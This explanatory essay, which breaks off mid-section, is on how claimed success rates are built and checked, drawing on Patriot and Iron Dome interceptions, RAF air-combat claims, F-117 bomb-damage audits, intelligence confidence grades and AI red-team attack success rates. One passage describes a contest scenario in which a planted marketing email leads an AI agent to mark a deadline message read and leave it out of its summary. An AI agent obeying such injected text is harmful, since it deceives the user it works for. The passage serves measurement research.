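# Standards of evidence for claimed interception and success rates of tested systems

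## What a claimed success rate is made of

A success rate is the number of cases in which a system did its job, divided by the number of cases that somebody decided to count. Armies publish success rates for missile defences, which use radars, computers and interceptor missiles to try to destroy incoming rockets and missiles in flight. Companies, universities and government institutes publish them for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, often after a red-team test, in which people or programs try to make a system fail.

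In both fields, the claimed success rate can change substantially even when the underlying events are the same. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) recounts that the US Army gave its Patriot air-defence missiles an overall success rate of 96 percent against Iraqi missiles in March 1991, but had lowered that figure to 59 percent by April 1992. In AI, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators on identical outputs in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. For one set of 520 replies from a single model, one evaluator classified 1.9 percent of attacks as successful and another classified 7.7 percent as successful.

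### The parts of a claim

A claimed success rate has five parts: a case, a success criterion, evidence about the outcome, a denominator, and an inference from the observed cases to future ones.

A case is the unit the publisher counts. For a missile defence, it might be one missile the attacker launches, one missile the defence fires at, or one interceptor used. For an AI system, it might be one message, or one harmful goal that an attacker pursues through hundreds of messages. The denominator is the set of cases among which the publisher counts successes, and it can be narrower than a reader would guess.

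The success criterion is the stated condition an outcome must meet to count as a success. Hitting a missile is one such condition, and a stricter one is a warhead kill, meaning that the incoming warhead is in pieces or can no longer explode. The missiles Iraq fired in 1991 typically broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere, with the warhead section falling ahead of a stream of debris, so an interceptor could hit part of a missile and leave the explosive intact. Wan and colleagues give an AI example in which a tester asks a model for fake news, and the model produces an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, with a note that it is false. A program that searches for refusal phrases finds none and records a successful attack, but a human reader may well decide that the headline could not plausibly harm anybody.

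The word "stated" in that definition asks for more than many publications deliver. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the matter to whichever evaluator they used. (Criteria do not explain the whole spread between evaluators, some of which is plain judge error: one of the eight flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.)

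People usually leave the last part, the step to future cases, unstated. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain it with an imaginary medical trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40 percent on the old one. Saying that those patients survived at those rates is a descriptive claim, which nobody can dispute. Saying that future patients would do so too is an inferential claim, which needs a defined population and enough patients. Saying that the new treatment is superior is an evaluative claim, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right thing to care about, given side effects and cost. Statisticians use the word estimand for the true quantity that a measured rate is meant to estimate. The claim "the system stops 90 percent" needs an estimand, unlike "we stopped 90 percent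 last night", so whoever makes it should be able to specify which attacks, by which enemy, and under what conditions.

### How an interception and a red-team test proceed

*Sensors and Command and Control*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists the stages of an interception as early warning, tracking, fire control, discrimination and kill assessment. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) describes them for Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the system that protects the United States against intercontinental missiles. Infrared satellites and forward radars detect a launch within about a minute. Larger radars then track the resulting cloud of objects, which contains the warhead, a spent rocket stage, other debris and perhaps decoys. The defenders fire one or more interceptors towards a predicted meeting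 point while other radars try to identify the warhead. Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle, which picks an object with its own infrared sensor and steers into its path. (The interceptors of the 1991 Patriot and of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, instead explode near the target and throw fragments at it.) Finally, sensors look for signs that the collision destroyed the target. This stage supplies much of the evidence for any later success rate, but that evidence is weak. The satellite sensors that the United States fielded for the job register flashes, and the society's physicists doubt that these could distinguish a shattered warhead from a shattered piece of booster.

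A red-team test of an AI system starts with a scenario. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. The models acted as agents, meaning they could use tools such as an email account as well as write text. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of one marketing email in the inbox. The attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The participant writes the hostile text, the agent runs, and a judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether the attack succeeded. Most scenarios in this contest used two judges. A program compared the agent's actions with the target action, and a language model scored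 the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the manipulation. Only scores above 7 passed. Testers usually report the attack success rate as the share of attack goals judged to have been met, but the organisers of this contest divided successes by attempts instead.

How much a success rate can show depends partly on the setting in which it was measured. In a controlled test of a missile defence, the testers choose the target and the time and can record everything, but each trial is expensive. The American Physical Society counts 20 intercept tests of the US homeland system since 1999, 11 of them successful, all under scripted conditions. Combat provides a real enemy and many more cases, but the records are poor. Patriot units engaged about 44 missiles in 1991, and Sullivan and colleagues consider these engagements more realistic and far more numerous than anything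 a test range could offer. But the crews did not routinely run data recorders, apparently for fear that they might cause malfunctions. Laboratory trials of an AI system are inexpensive to repeat and fully logged, but they are artificial. In the contest reported by Dziemian and colleagues, participants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, and do not offer them as a forecast of how often real attacks succeed. The single-turn limit, however, tends to understate the risk, since a real attacker might watch the agent's response and try again.

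### One barrage, five rates

An invented example shows how much a success rate depends on the criterion and the denominator. An enemy launches 100 missiles in one night. Ten fail in flight. Thirty head for open ground, and the defenders let them fall. The defenders fire two interceptors at each of the remaining 60, or 120 in all. Interceptors hit 54 of the 60 missiles, leaving 48 without a working warhead. The other six still have working warheads, as do the six that the interceptors missed, so 12 live warheads come down on the defended area.

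| Rate | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 54 strikes out of 60 missiles engaged | When the defenders fire at a missile, how often do they hit it? |
| 80 percent | 48 warhead kills out of 60 missiles engaged | When they fire at a missile, how often do they stop its warhead? |
| 48 percent | 48 warhead kills out of 100 launches | How much of what the enemy launched did the defenders disarm? |
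| 45 percent | 54 strikes out of 120 interceptors | How many hits did the defenders get for the interceptors they spent? |
| 88 percent | 88 launches out of 100 | How often did a launch put no live warhead on the defended area? |

All five figures are correct. The drop from 90 to 80 percent comes only from changing the criterion, and the drop from 80 to 48 percent only from changing the denominator. The 48 percent looks poor partly because it counts as failures the missiles that the defenders sensibly ignored because they were going to land in a field. The 88 percent overstates the interceptors' performance if read as a measure of it, because 40 of those 88 launches failed through the enemy's own bad engines and bad aim. A resident of the city cares about the 88 percent, or more directly about the 12 explosions. A government deciding whether to buy more of the same interceptor should look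 at the 80 percent, and also at the 45 percent if the enemy can build missiles faster than the government can buy interceptors.

In real barrages, Iron Dome's success rate depends on whether it is measured against all rockets launched or only those engaged. To save interceptors, the system ignores rockets that it predicts will land in open terrain rather than populated areas, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*. *Iron Dome intercepts 90% of Gaza rockets*, from the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that nearly 1,200 rockets were launched from Gaza over two days. About 300 fell inside Gaza, a third of the other 900 fell in open territory, and Iron Dome intercepted 90 percent of the remaining 600. That makes about 540 interceptions, or 45 percent of launches, and some 60 rockets that got through. The American Physical Society gives both rates for the system, 80 to 90 percent of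 rockets engaged and 40 to 45 percent of rockets launched, but few headlines include both. When Israel claimed about 90 percent in the fighting of May 2021, *Iron Dome sustains interception rate*, from the defence publisher Janes, explained that the figure left out rockets heading for unprotected areas.

Two success rates can seem to contradict each other because their denominators differ. Israel claimed that Iron Dome intercepted 92 percent of rockets in the 2014 war in Gaza. In The Conversation's *As missiles fly, a look at Israel's Iron Dome interceptor*, an outside researcher estimated 59 to 75 percent. He counted every threatening rocket anywhere in Israel, including in towns that had no battery nearby, while the official figure covered only the areas that Iron Dome defended. He found 92 percent plausible for those areas.

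### Intercept attempts and engagements

The 45 percent in the table needs more careful reading than the other figures. An intercept attempt is one interceptor fired at one incoming missile. An engagement is all the intercept attempts against one incoming missile. The invented barrage had 120 attempts and 60 engagements.

Dividing the number of targets destroyed by the number of interceptors fired can understate each interceptor's chance of hitting. If a system fires two interceptors at each target and destroys 90 percent of the targets, the division gives 45 percent, but it counts the second interceptor as a failure even when the first has left it nothing to hit. Suppose each interceptor has the same chance *k* of striking and that the chances are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* interceptors strikes is then 1 − (1 − *k*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 0.90 with *n* = 2 gives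 *k* of about 0.68. Engineers call the chance that one interceptor destroys its target the single-shot probability of kill, and a count of interceptors spent is not enough to determine it.

In October 2017 President Trump said on television that the United States had missiles that could knock out a missile in the air "97 percent of the time", and that if you sent two of them the target was certain to go down. He had probably heard a correct figure for an engagement and taken it for a single interceptor. *Deadly Overconfidence* (Panda and Narang, 2017) traces the number's likely origin. The homeland system had by then succeeded in 10 of 18 tests, or about 56 percent for each interceptor. The United States would be expected to fire four at each incoming missile, and with *k* at 57 percent the formula gives 97 percent. The error matters because the supply of interceptors is limited. Firing four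 at each of 11 missiles would use up the 44 interceptors then planned, and Panda and Narang put the chance of stopping all 11 at 66 percent.

Four interceptors that each have a 57 percent chance of a kill have a 97 percent chance together only if their failures are independent. Wilkening's *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (1999) also accounts for common mode failures, which make every shot at a target fail, such as when the radar never finds the warhead or the computer classifies it as a decoy. The chance of a kill is then P × [1 − (1 − *k*)<sup>*n*</sup>], where P is the chance that no common mode failure occurs, *k* is each interceptor's chance of a kill if none occurs, and *n* is the number of interceptors. If P is 0.95, the four interceptors have about a 92 percent chance of a kill, and adding more cannot raise it above 95 percent.

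Red-team tests have the same two levels, but here repetition helps the attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues call the name "attack success rate" misleading because in most studies it means the fraction of goals achieved, and a goal may get many tries. Using the same formula as for interceptors, they calculate that a harmful request with a 1 percent chance of success on each try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, the number used in one published method. The two levels can give very different rates. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a contest with about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes, or roughly 3.4 percent. On a subset called ART, it reports violations for 20 to 60 percent of target behaviours after one query, and for nearly all of them, on most models, after ten. Even the single-query figure is far above 3.4 percent,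 so the attacks in that subset were presumably much stronger than the contest's average, and repetition explains only part of the gap.

### Confirmed and inferred results

The invented barrage specifies the true outcome of every engagement. No army is given this information, so somebody has to establish each outcome. A confirmed result is one established by evidence that would very probably have looked different had the system failed. An inferred result is one concluded from an indirect sign or from the absence of contrary evidence.

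In missile defence, a recovered warhead section containing fragments of the interceptor confirms that the interceptor damaged the warhead. If an engagement is counted as a success because nobody found damage on the ground, that result is inferred, and its reliability depends on the search. In Saudi Arabia in 1991, a single engineer examined the sites of about a third of the engagements, days or weeks afterwards, when people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris. He could easily have found no trace of a warhead that had landed and exploded.

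In AI tests, a complete log of actions can provide the same kind of evidence as the recovered warhead. If the attacker's goal was to have an email marked as read and the log contains no such action, the safeguard held. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran also includes many inferred results, which are easier to overlook. Participants made 271,588 attempts but submitted only 67,634 for judgement, of which 8,648 succeeded. The organisers divide successes by all attempts, which gives a rate of 3.2 percent, whereas dividing by submissions would give 12.8 percent. About three-quarters of the attempts therefore count as failed attacks although no judge looked at them. This inference is fair because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, and could win prize money by submitting anything that seemed to work. It would still miss a success that the participant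 did not recognise.

### Who gains from a high rate

An army at war has good reasons to publicize a high interception rate, which reassures the people under rocket fire and may discourage the attackers. The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest* points out that outsiders cannot verify the interception claims, and that the Israeli military might be tempted to exaggerate because it wants its opponents to think the interceptors are excellent. The people best placed to score a system also tend to be responsible for it. For example, the Patriot Program Office carried out the Army's two studies of Patriot, with technical support from Raytheon, which built the system. Probably no one else could have done the studies quickly, since the data were secret and few outsiders understood the equipment.

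All of this can happen without anyone lying. The invented barrage gives a publisher five true rates to choose from, and it can reasonably argue for the highest on the grounds that a defence shouldn't be penalised for rightly ignoring a rocket. Doubtful cases also call for judgement, and people who have spent years on a system will often judge them favourably in good faith. The conditions attached to a figure then drop away as it passes from an engineer to a briefing to an interview, as they seem to have done with the 97 percent.

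For AI systems, whether a high or low attack success rate is flattering depends on who publishes it. A company that sells a model benefits from a low rate, or equivalently a high share of attacks blocked, while a researcher with a new attack method benefits from a high one. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that a researcher can get a high rate just by changing how many tries count towards each goal. In the literature they reviewed, the definition of the rate was often ambiguous and the published code often omitted the calculation, so an outsider cannot recompute the figure on any other basis.

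## Grades of evidence: confirmed, probable and inferred results

Institutions that have to score hundreds or thousands of outcomes usually sort them into several grades rather than just confirmed and inferred. They set a rule for moving a case up from one grade to the next, and often publish a total for the top grade alone. The strictness of the rule largely determines whether they more often leave out real successes or count false ones. Air forces faced this problem early, and for some battles historians can check the scores against the enemy's records.

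### Air-combat claims

In August 1940, as the German air force fought for control of the sky over southern England, the two sides were publishing very different loss figures. A member of Parliament asked how the Royal Air Force (RAF) verified its own. The air minister, Sir Archibald Sinclair, gave the answer recorded in Hansard (1940), the record of parliamentary debates. The RAF counted an enemy aircraft as "certainly destroyed" if somebody saw it hit the ground or the sea, break up in the air, or go down in flames. "Probably destroyed" meant that it had left the fight in a state that suggested it would not get home. "Damaged" covered aircraft with faults such as a stopped engine or parts shot away. An intelligence officer at each station questioned the returning pilots, and questioned them again if there was doubt. Official communiqués used only the "certainly destroyed" grade.

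Sinclair told the House that the reports tended to err on the low side, because some aircraft in the two lower grades must have crashed on the way home and nobody claimed the aircraft shot down by pilots who did not return. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who commanded the British fighters, reasoned similarly in a despatch printed in The London Gazette (1946). He accepted that pilots sometimes overstated and that two of them could fire at the same aircraft without knowing it, but he expected the uncounted losses among the "probable" and "damaged" to make up for this.

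Hansard's *Battle of Britain Enemy Losses* compares the RAF's claims with the records of the German High Command. Between 10 July and 31 October 1940, the RAF claimed 2,692 aircraft destroyed, while the German records list 1,733 destroyed and 643 damaged. The claims were therefore about 55 percent too high. They also exceed the German total for destroyed and damaged aircraft combined by 316, so if the German records are complete, at least that many claims must have been duplicates or mistakes.

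| Phase of the battle, 1940 | RAF claims | Destroyed in German records | Claims per recorded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July to 7 August | 188 | 192 | 0.98 |
| 8 to 23 August | 755 | 430 | 1.76 |
| 24 August to 6 September | 643 | 378 | 1.70 |
| 7 to 30 September | 846 | 435 | 1.94 |
| 1 to 31 October | 260 | 325 | 0.80 |

(The German rows add up to 1,760, which is 27 more than the printed total, so the phases are a little less reliable than the totals.)

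The same rule gave slightly low figures in quiet weeks and nearly double the true figure in September. The minister who presented the comparison noted that the estimates ran high when very large forces were in action. Double counting is the most likely reason. The rule tested whether an aircraft had gone down, but not whether someone else had already claimed it. If three pilots fired at one bomber and it went down in flames, all three could honestly report what they saw. Each squadron then sent its numbers to headquarters, where nobody could tell from the numbers that two squadrons had claimed the same aircraft.

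Gunners aboard bombers had this problem worse, since many of them fired at each passing fighter. On 9 October 1942 American bombers attacked factories at Lille in northern France. A newspaper report in the collection of the National Library of New Zealand gives the first announced score as 48 German aircraft destroyed, 38 probably destroyed and 19 damaged. American Air Museum's *VIII Bomber Command 14* lists 25, 38 and 44. Reviewers had evidently moved about two dozen cases from the top grade to the bottom one. Later accounts put the real German loss at a single aircraft, so regrading removed about half of the error but left the published figure at 25 times that number. Presumably the reviewers had little evidence beyond the same gunners' reports.

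Claims made over friendly ground can be checked better, because people can search for the wreck. The RAF official history hosted on ibiblio describes a few nights in August 1940 when anti-aircraft gunners claimed three bombers and searchers found none of them. A rule requiring a wreck would have excluded all three claims, along with every claim for an aircraft that fell into the English Channel.

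### Counting only what a camera shows

Some modern counts of war losses require visual evidence. Oryx, a website whose volunteers have recorded Russian and Ukrainian equipment losses since 2022, lists a tank or a gun only if a photograph or video shows it. An army's statement that it destroyed something is not enough. The volunteers can change an entry from damaged to destroyed if a clearer image appears.

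A count of visually confirmed losses includes few false cases, mainly wrecks counted twice because they were photographed from different sides and wrecks assigned to the wrong army, which is easy to do when both armies use the same Soviet models. It misses every loss that nobody filmed, or that somebody filmed and kept private. The total is therefore a minimum, and how far it falls below the true number varies. Suppose cameras record 80 percent of lost tanks, which tend to burn near the front where drones are always overhead, and 40 percent of lost howitzers, which sit further back. An army that loses 100 of each will appear to have lost twice as many tanks as howitzers. Confirmed losses can also rise from one month to the next because more drones were flying, even if the fighting was no heavier.

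A strict count is useful alongside a loose one. If an army claims 300 tanks destroyed and photographs show 180, the true figure probably lies between the two, and a reader given only one number cannot tell how wide that range is.

### Bomb damage in the 1991 air campaign

In bomb damage assessment, air forces determine where a weapon landed, what it damaged, and whether the target still functions. The grade given to a claimed success rises as the evidence improves, from the pilot's word, to a video of the impact, to later images and intelligence about whether the radar or headquarters is still working. If assessors demand too much evidence, crews risk their lives bombing targets already destroyed, and if they demand too little, a working radar drops off the target list.

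The best-documented audit of such scoring covers the American-led air campaign against Iraq in January and February 1991. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for the US Congress, published an unclassified summary, *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), and then a largely declassified full report, *Operation Desert Storm* (1997). The auditors concluded that many postwar claims by the Defense Department and the manufacturers were "overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the best available data, or unverifiable".

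GAO's most detailed case is the F-117, a single-seat stealth aircraft that flew at night and dropped laser-guided bombs. The Defense Department told Congress that F-117s had dropped 2,040 bombs and hit with 1,634 of them, or 80 percent. The evidence was video of the pilot's display, which analysts at the aircraft's wing reviewed after each night's strikes. The wing's database listed 1,677 hits. GAO found that 535 of these, or 32 percent, had no supporting video or conflicted with other information in the same database.

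Some of the 535 hits fall under more than one heading. For 96 hits there was no video, only the pilot's account. For 69 the video was poor or did not show the impact, and 49 carried remarks such as "Dud wpn" or "Hit on wrong bunker". The largest group, 360 hits, had recorded miss distances of 1.6 to 164.5 metres from the aimpoint.

This last group is the weakest part of the auditors' case. Half of those bombs landed within about 5 metres, and a former intelligence officer of the wing reasonably pointed out that a large bomb landing 4 feet from a radar achieves its purpose. The missing videos are harder to excuse. The wing's wartime intelligence chief told GAO that there was no justification for claiming hits when the available video did not show the impact.

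The wing had also changed its success criterion. In peacetime training it scored a bomb as a miss if there was no video, and as a "gross error" if it landed more than 3 feet from the aimpoint. During the war it scored a hit whenever its officials concluded that the bomb had probably hurt the enemy, so a bomb that missed its bunker and struck the one next door counted as a hit. In its published account of the war, the Air Force described a rule at least as strict as the peacetime one, under which a bomb that hit the right building but missed the chosen vent or door counted as a miss. Either criterion is defensible, but the public was given a rate scored under the loose one and a description of the strict one.

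The evidence required also depended on the aircraft. When pilots of the A-10, a slow ground-attack aircraft, claimed three destroyed tanks, Air Force analysts credited one. F-111F bomber crews got credit for half of the tank kills supported only by their own reports. F-117 pilots got full credit for uncorroborated hits, on the ground that their aircraft had shown superior accuracy. This reasoning is circular, because the accuracy figure included those hits. It also spoils any comparison between the aircraft, because the F-117, which had the best score, was scored the most leniently.

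GAO's own estimate ranged from about 55 percent, if every doubtful hit was a miss, to 80 percent, if every one was real. The auditors thought some of the doubtful hits were real and others clearly were not, and said the data did not allow them to assess each bomb individually.

A second range in the same report also caused confusion. A quarter of the planned F-117 strikes ended with no bomb dropped, mostly because of bad weather. Multiplying the 75 percent chance of release by the hit rate gives 41 to 60 percent, the chance that a *scheduled* strike hit its target. The report's cover letter calls this the "bomb hit rate". The Defense Department conceded in a comment that the 80 percent figure was exaggerated, but then said that two out of every five bombs delivered were on target. That is also wrong, and it understates the aircraft's accuracy, because the 41 percent includes strikes that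 delivered no bombs.

The success rate falls again when it counts disabled targets rather than hits. Lockheed, which made the F-117, claimed that on the first night the aircraft struck 37 high-value targets and collapsed Iraq's air defences. According to the wing's own data, they hit 21 of the 37. They reportedly hit nine of the 15 targets that belonged to the air-defence network. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, assessed 11 of those 15 and found that two needed no further attack, eight still functioned and one was unclear. An intelligence summary from the fifth day described the network as "down but not out".

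The Defense Department reported a 98 percent success rate for the Tomahawk, a cruise missile fired from ships and submarines. This was the success rate of the launching system, based on 282 of 288 launched missiles switching to cruise flight. It does not measure how many hit their targets. In April 1991 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that 85 percent had hit, assuming that Tomahawks had caused all the damage at an aimpoint even where other weapons had also attacked it.

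The Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Navy, later reviewed the images with the Defense Intelligence Agency. Censors removed the resulting hit rate from GAO's published text but left in the statement that about as many missiles failed to arrive as hit their targets. Others arrived but landed wide, so the hit rate cannot have been much above half of the 230 missiles that the analysts could assess. The analysts defined a hit generously, counting even a missile that landed in the dirt and scratched its aimpoint with a fragment. They excluded 30 missiles set to burst in the air because the images could not show their effects. That seems right, provided that nobody quotes the rate as if it covered every missile.

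GAO also tested the claim that a laser-guided bomb meant "one target, one bomb". It reported that aircraft delivered, on average, more than 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target assessed as destroyed.

The Air Force Association, which campaigns for the service, replied in its publication, Air & Space Forces Magazine. *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996) argues that planners often sent a second bomb as insurance, so a count of bombs per target does not show that the first one missed. This is a good objection, and it also applies to success rates calculated by dividing missiles destroyed by interceptors fired. The article puts the real figure at 2.2 guided weapons per destroyed target, compared with 176 bombs in Vietnam and 9,000 in the Second World War. It gives no source for the 2.2, which is hard to reconcile with 11 tons, the weight of eleven 2,000-pound bombs.

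The article's other main criticism is that GAO based its conclusions on damage data it had called faulty. Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, added that the auditors had averaged all strikes between two damage assessments, so an early attack on a defended target counted the same as a late one on an undefended target. Frederick Frostic, another Pentagon official, said in The Spokesman-Review that commanders had sent the more complex weapons against the toughest defences, which made a comparison with older weapons impossible.

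These objections seriously weaken GAO's suggestion that expensive aircraft were not generally more capable than cheap ones. That comparison needs sound outcome data for each aircraft, and GAO acknowledged that the assessments could not show which weapon had caused which damage. The objections do not weaken GAO's challenge to the 80 percent hit rate, which nobody could verify because the data were bad. The Association was also answering the short summary of 1996, which had almost no supporting detail, and the findings about the missing videos came out nine months later. GAO itself allowed that the F-117's real hit rate may well have been "unprecedented".

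### Ranking the kinds of evidence

A piece of evidence helps to the extent that it turns up more often after a success than after a failure. Statisticians divide the first chance by the second and call the result the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

odds of success after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

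A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability of success unchanged. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 3 raises that probability to 75 percent, and a ratio of 19 raises it to 95 percent.

Recovered wreckage is usually the strongest evidence of an interception, provided that the marks on it point to the interceptor, since missiles like Iraq's could break up on their own. Wreckage is scarce, though, so a scorer who requires it will leave out most real successes.

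Agreement between several independent sensors comes next. Control-room screens that all draw on one radar count as one sensor. Suppose a radar reports a kill after 90 percent of kills and 30 percent of failures, a likelihood ratio of 3, and an infrared camera does equally well. If their errors are independent, two reports of a kill have a combined ratio of 9, which raises the probability of a kill from 50 to 90 percent. If the same things cause false reports from both, such as debris from a spent booster, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at the 75 percent reached after the first.

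The F-117's video is an example of evidence from a single sensor. A clear picture of a bomb going through a roof is excellent evidence. But the impact happened at night, almost directly beneath the aircraft, and there was no other way to see it, so when the tape was bad there was no other evidence to use.

Reports from the weapon's operators rank lower, even when the operators are honest and trained. At most 64 percent of the RAF's "certainly destroyed" claims could have matched a separate German loss, and in September 1940 the share was about half. A pilot's report is stronger evidence when nobody else was shooting at the same aircraft.

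Absence of damage ranks last because its value depends entirely on how well somebody looked for damage. This order is only rough, since a sharp video is better evidence than a rusty fragment that a farmer hands in a month later.

### When nobody finds a crater

Suppose a defender engages a missile and starts with no idea whether the interceptor killed the warhead, so the prior probability, meaning the probability before anyone looks at the ground, is 50 percent. After a kill there is a 95 percent chance that searchers find no crater. (The other 5 percent allows for falling debris that digs a hole of its own.) After a failure the warhead lands and explodes, but the search is poor, and it misses the crater 60 percent of the time. The searchers find nothing. The probability of a kill is then

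0.50 × 0.95 / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61

The search has raised the estimate only from 50 to 61 percent. With a thorough search that misses only 5 percent of craters, the 0.60 in the formula would become 0.05 and the estimate would rise to 95 percent, although the result recorded in the field would be "no crater found" in both cases.

The poor search provides much stronger evidence against a kill than for one. If it finds a crater, the probability of a kill drops to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11 percent. A few craters found by a careless survey can therefore be strong evidence against a claimed success rate, even though a hundred reports of no crater from the same survey would do little to support it.

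The distortion becomes serious when an army adds up the cases. Suppose 50 of 100 engagements were kills, and the army counts every engagement in which it finds no crater as a success. With the poor search, it will count about 47 or 48 of the kills and 30 of the failures, and announce a success rate of about 78 percent. It will announce the correct rate, 50 percent, if it uses the thorough search.

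An analyst who knows how often searchers miss craters can estimate the true kill rate. If *p* is the true share of kills and *s* the share of engagements without a crater, then *s* = 0.95*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*s* − 0.60) / 0.35. With *s* = 0.775, this gives the true 50 percent. But the estimate is sensitive to the miss rate. If the searchers really missed 70 percent of craters, the same 0.775 implies a true rate of 30 percent, and if they missed 50 percent it implies 61. An army that wants to score its defence by looking for damage therefore has to measure its searchers' miss rate first, perhaps by sending them to an area where it already knows the position of every crater. Confidence in a single kill also depends heavily on the prior. An analyst who is 80 percent sure of a kill before the poor search will be only 86 percent sure after it finds no crater.

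### Grades that mean a number and grades that only rank

A probability of 61 percent has a fixed meaning, and anybody can test a long run of such statements by counting how many came true. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, makes this possible for words by tying seven phrases used by US intelligence agencies to percentages. "Almost no chance" means 1 to 5 percent, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55, "likely" 55 to 80, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. If an agency calls a thousand things likely and only 400 of them happen, it has been using the word wrongly. A kill that rests on the poor search would count as "likely".

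The same directive lets analysts state their confidence in a judgment, as in "high confidence". Confidence depends on the amount and quality of the source material and on how coherent the reasoning is. The directive assigns no numbers to confidence levels, and it forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers were confusing the two.

A National Intelligence University paper (2024), based on information up to April 2019, harshly criticizes how the directive's levels have worked in practice. The directive never defined them. Most agencies agreed on the labels high, moderate and low but used different criteria, with some considering the number of assumptions or the chance of deception and others looking mainly at sources. Analysts also appeared to default to "moderate", which protects them from being badly wrong in either direction but gives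 the reader very little information.

The paper also questions whether likelihood and confidence can be kept apart. In one of its invented examples, an analyst writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, then adds that confidence in this judgment is low. The paper calls this nonsensical, which is hard to dispute, since an analyst with weak sources should not be almost certain. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reapproved its standards in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

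Confidence levels such as high, medium and low only rank claims against each other. They can help a commander decide which claims to recheck first, but they cannot be added up to estimate the number of real kills. Suppose a defence reports 10 kills at 95 percent probability, 20 at 70 percent and 10 at 30 percent. If the percentages are sound, the expected number of real kills is 9.5 + 14 + 3, or 26.5 out of 40. If it instead reports 10 high-confidence kills, 20 medium and 10 low, the expected number cannot be calculated without knowing how often claims at each level turn out to be real.

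The RAF's top grade falls between the two kinds. It had an exact condition for entry, and the word "certainly" suggested that nearly 100 percent of the claims were true, but the actual share varied with the intensity of the fighting. Checking the claims against German records revealed this variation, which the definition alone could not show. Readers should want a similar check before they use the US Army's high, medium and low confidence grades for its Patriot kills in calculations, or the assurance levels proposed for outside audits of AI companies.

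## Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War: one set of engagements, conflicting scores

Historians could check the RAF's claims because the German air force kept its own record of the same battle. No similar record exists for Patriot, because Iraq had little means of knowing what happened to a missile after launch. Everyone who has scored the 1991 Patriot engagements has therefore relied on data stored by the defenders' equipment, evidence found on the ground, and footage that television crews happened to shoot. Their scores range from zero to 96 percent.

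The targets were Al-Hussein missiles, which almost everybody called Scuds, after the Soviet missile from which Iraq made them. Iraqi engineers had lengthened the fuel tanks and cut the warhead from about 1,000 kilograms to 300, which doubled the range to some 600 kilometres. About 80 of these missiles flew well enough to land in or near Israel or Saudi Arabia. Patriot units engaged about 44, roughly 28 of them over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. The exact count remains secret, but Sullivan and colleagues, who began their work as a panel that the American Physical Society appointed in 1993, think 44 is right to within two. (It includes one Scud at which a software fault stopped the battery from firing at all, and the Army scores that one as a failure.)

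### How 96 percent became 59

On 15 February 1991, while the war was still going on, President Bush visited the Raytheon plant that built Patriot and announced that 42 Scuds had been engaged and 41 intercepted, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992). A month later an Army official told a congressional committee that Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it fired at, which is 96 percent. In May the Army gave separate success rates of 80 percent for Saudi Arabia and 50 percent for Israel, and in April 1992 it cut these to 70 and 40. Weighting each pair by the number of engagements gives the overall figures:

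May 1991: (0.80 × 28 + 0.50 × 16) / 44 ≈ 69 percent

April 1992: (0.70 × 28 + 0.40 × 16) / 44 ≈ 59 percent

The Defense Department still stood by 59 percent when Sullivan and colleagues published their review in 1999.

As the claimed success rates fell, their wording also changed. Early statements referred to Scuds intercepted, but in April 1992 the Army said it was confident that over 70 and over 40 percent of the engagements "were successful". The Los Angeles Times (1992) pointed out that "successful" was ambiguous, since the Army claimed only about two dozen warhead kills. The fall in the rates probably came partly from a stricter criterion and partly from a closer look at the evidence. Outsiders cannot separate the two effects because the Army kept its scores for individual engagements secret.

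Officials had some warning that the wartime figures were uncertain. At a Pentagon briefing on 25 January 1991, Lieutenant General Thomas Kelly told reporters that even some hours after an attack it was very hard to tell what had happened and which pieces had fallen where, and that in some cases nobody would ever know for certain. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a Congressional Research Service review, reprints the briefing.

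### What the Army called a kill

After the war, the Army scored every engagement as a warhead kill, a mission kill or no kill. A warhead kill meant that Patriot made the Scud's warhead explode or burn, or turned it into a dud. A mission kill meant that Patriot diverted the Scud and there was no significant damage on the ground in the defended area. No kill meant that a full-scale explosion on the ground caused significant damage.

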